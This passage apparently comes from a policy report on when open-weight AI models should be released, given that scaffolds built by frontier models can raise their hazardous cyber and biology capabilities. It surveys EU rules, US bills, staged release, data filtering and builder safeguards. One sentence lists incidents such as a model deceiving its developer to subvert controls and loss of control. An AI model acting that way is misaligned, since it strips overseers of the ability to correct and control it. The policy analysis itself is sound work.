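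In other cases, the gap between models narrows with better scaffolds. On CyberGym-E2E, GPT-OSS-120B leads Gemma-4-31B by 18.5 points in a plain scaffold but by only 3.2 in scaffolds built by Opus 5.5. Comparing unassisted scores can therefore make a new model look much further behind than it would be in use.

Because GPT-OSS-120B is already available, a rule based only on marginal risk would approve Gemma-4-31B here. It would also keep approving similar models, however capable they all became with scaffolds built by frontier models. A rule based only on absolute capability would block Gemma-4-31B, but this would barely reduce the danger while people could still use GPT-OSS-120B.

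One compromise is to compare each new model with the open models and scaffolds that existed on a fixed date. This would reveal the accumulation of small increases in risk that Tse and colleagues and OpenAI both warned about. But the baseline would soon become outdated. Compared with January's models, a model released in December would look riskier than it was. Developers could instead report both the marginal risk, which bears on whether to release the model, and the total risk, which defenders need to prepare for.

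### What laws and bills require

The EU has the clearest rules on later enhancement. Its code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment. The code also uses a marginal comparison, waiving its security commitments for a model less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public.

The EU's AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source general-purpose models, unless they pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Adding a scaffold does not change that count. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If so, a model trained with a quarter of the threshold compute could, with one of these enhancements, perform like a model above the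 threshold without taking on the extra duties, unless the European Commission designated it on other grounds.

Amodei wants developers to test both open and closed models before release, and *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants the testing to be mandatory. But in August the White House was planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the exemption applied to models made by US companies, and that the White House did not plan to publish the review's framework. Without the framework, outsiders could not check what help the tests assumed a model would have.

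Congress has also considered legislation that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main frontier AI bills before Congress by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the checks. The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

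A power to block an open-weight model is most useful before the weights are published. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An order issued after publication could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but would not affect those already downloaded. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. American law would also have little power over the Chinese companies that publish many of the leading open models.

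The sponsors' announcement does not mention open weights or improvements after release, though Jacobs calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes". The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July comes closer to addressing later improvements. It requires "ongoing assessments", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These could cover a released model that performs better in a new scaffold. But the requirements vary with the developer's size and the bill focuses on the largest developers, so a company that releases only small models might have few duties or none.

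*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, lists three kinds of critical safety incident that require no actual harm: unauthorised access to weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model. Discovering that a new scaffold has made a public model dangerous doesn't clearly count as any of them.

A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, which is not a bill before Congress, has a similar gap. It treats anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its weights as the developer of the result. Building a scaffold would not make someone a developer, even if the scaffold raised the model's score more than fine-tuning could.

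None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in December.

### Responses beyond the threshold

Developers and governments have other ways to reduce the risk, and some of them would also make a threshold easier to apply.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends this kind of graded openness instead of a single choice between releasing the weights and keeping them private. Developers would be able to share more capable models under suitable conditions and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse.

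Staged release suits the scaffold problem particularly well because outsiders can build a scaffold around a hosted model, whereas they usually need the weights to fine-tune it as they like. A few months of hosted access would let many people, using different builder models, try to raise the model's score while the developer could still withdraw it. If the best score was still rising at the end of that period, the developer would have a good reason to delay releasing the weights.

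However, the hosted period shows only what scaffold builders can do at that time, and safeguards on the hosted version may hide some of what the model could do without them. Giving the weights to vetted users as an intermediate step adds another risk, because one leaked copy would amount to a full release.

Retesting a model after release can't reverse a mistaken release, but it can show defenders that the model has become more dangerous. It would also show how much scores typically rise in the first and second years after release, which developers need to know to set their safety margins. No published study gives that figure for hazardous tasks, so any margin for future builders is largely guesswork at present. A government institute may be better placed to do the retesting, because developers have little incentive to pay for results that might embarrass them.

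Removing hazardous material from the training data affects the weights, so its effect remains after release. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Sophie Kim, 2026) describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models scored near chance on questions about biological risks and kept their general abilities. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they still scored well below models trained on unfiltered data. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

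The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them while they worked. Filtering would therefore defeat a scaffold that relies on the model's own knowledge, but not one that contains the missing facts. To get the second kind, an attacker would have to find those facts elsewhere or get the frontier model building the scaffold to include them. Filtering looks less promising in cybersecurity, where attackers need largely the same knowledge that programmers and defenders use every day.

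Safeguards on the builder complement filtering. The provider of a closed frontier model can refuse to write scaffolds for hazardous tasks and look for accounts that test them on small open models. Uren points out that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look identical unless the provider knows what the user intends. Oathout and colleagues add that most people who ask for this kind of help are developers, students and defenders, so broad refusals would mainly hurt them. They think that refusing dangerous details by default does little harm in most other areas. Builder safeguards therefore suit biology and chemistry better than cybersecurity.

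Such safeguards can remove at most the builder increment, and they remove less if an open model such as GLM-5.1 builds scaffolds nearly as well as the closed models do.

Preparing defenders works whichever model an attacker uses, including open models already released. AISI treats the four-to-seven-month lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders to act. The lag is a less reliable measure of that time when scaffolds are involved, because a new frontier model can build a scaffold that improves an old open model as soon as the frontier model becomes available. Defenders would have to plan for how open models perform in the newest scaffolds, which may leave them less than four to seven months.

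The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that the attack frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

Automated defence is further behind. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By then, software makers had spent the summer issuing patches at record rates and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, but the NCSC reported such a rise two months later. Patches also protect only the organisations that install them. Biology has no equally quick remedy, so a release threshold for biological capabilities can rely less on defenders than one for cyber capabilities.
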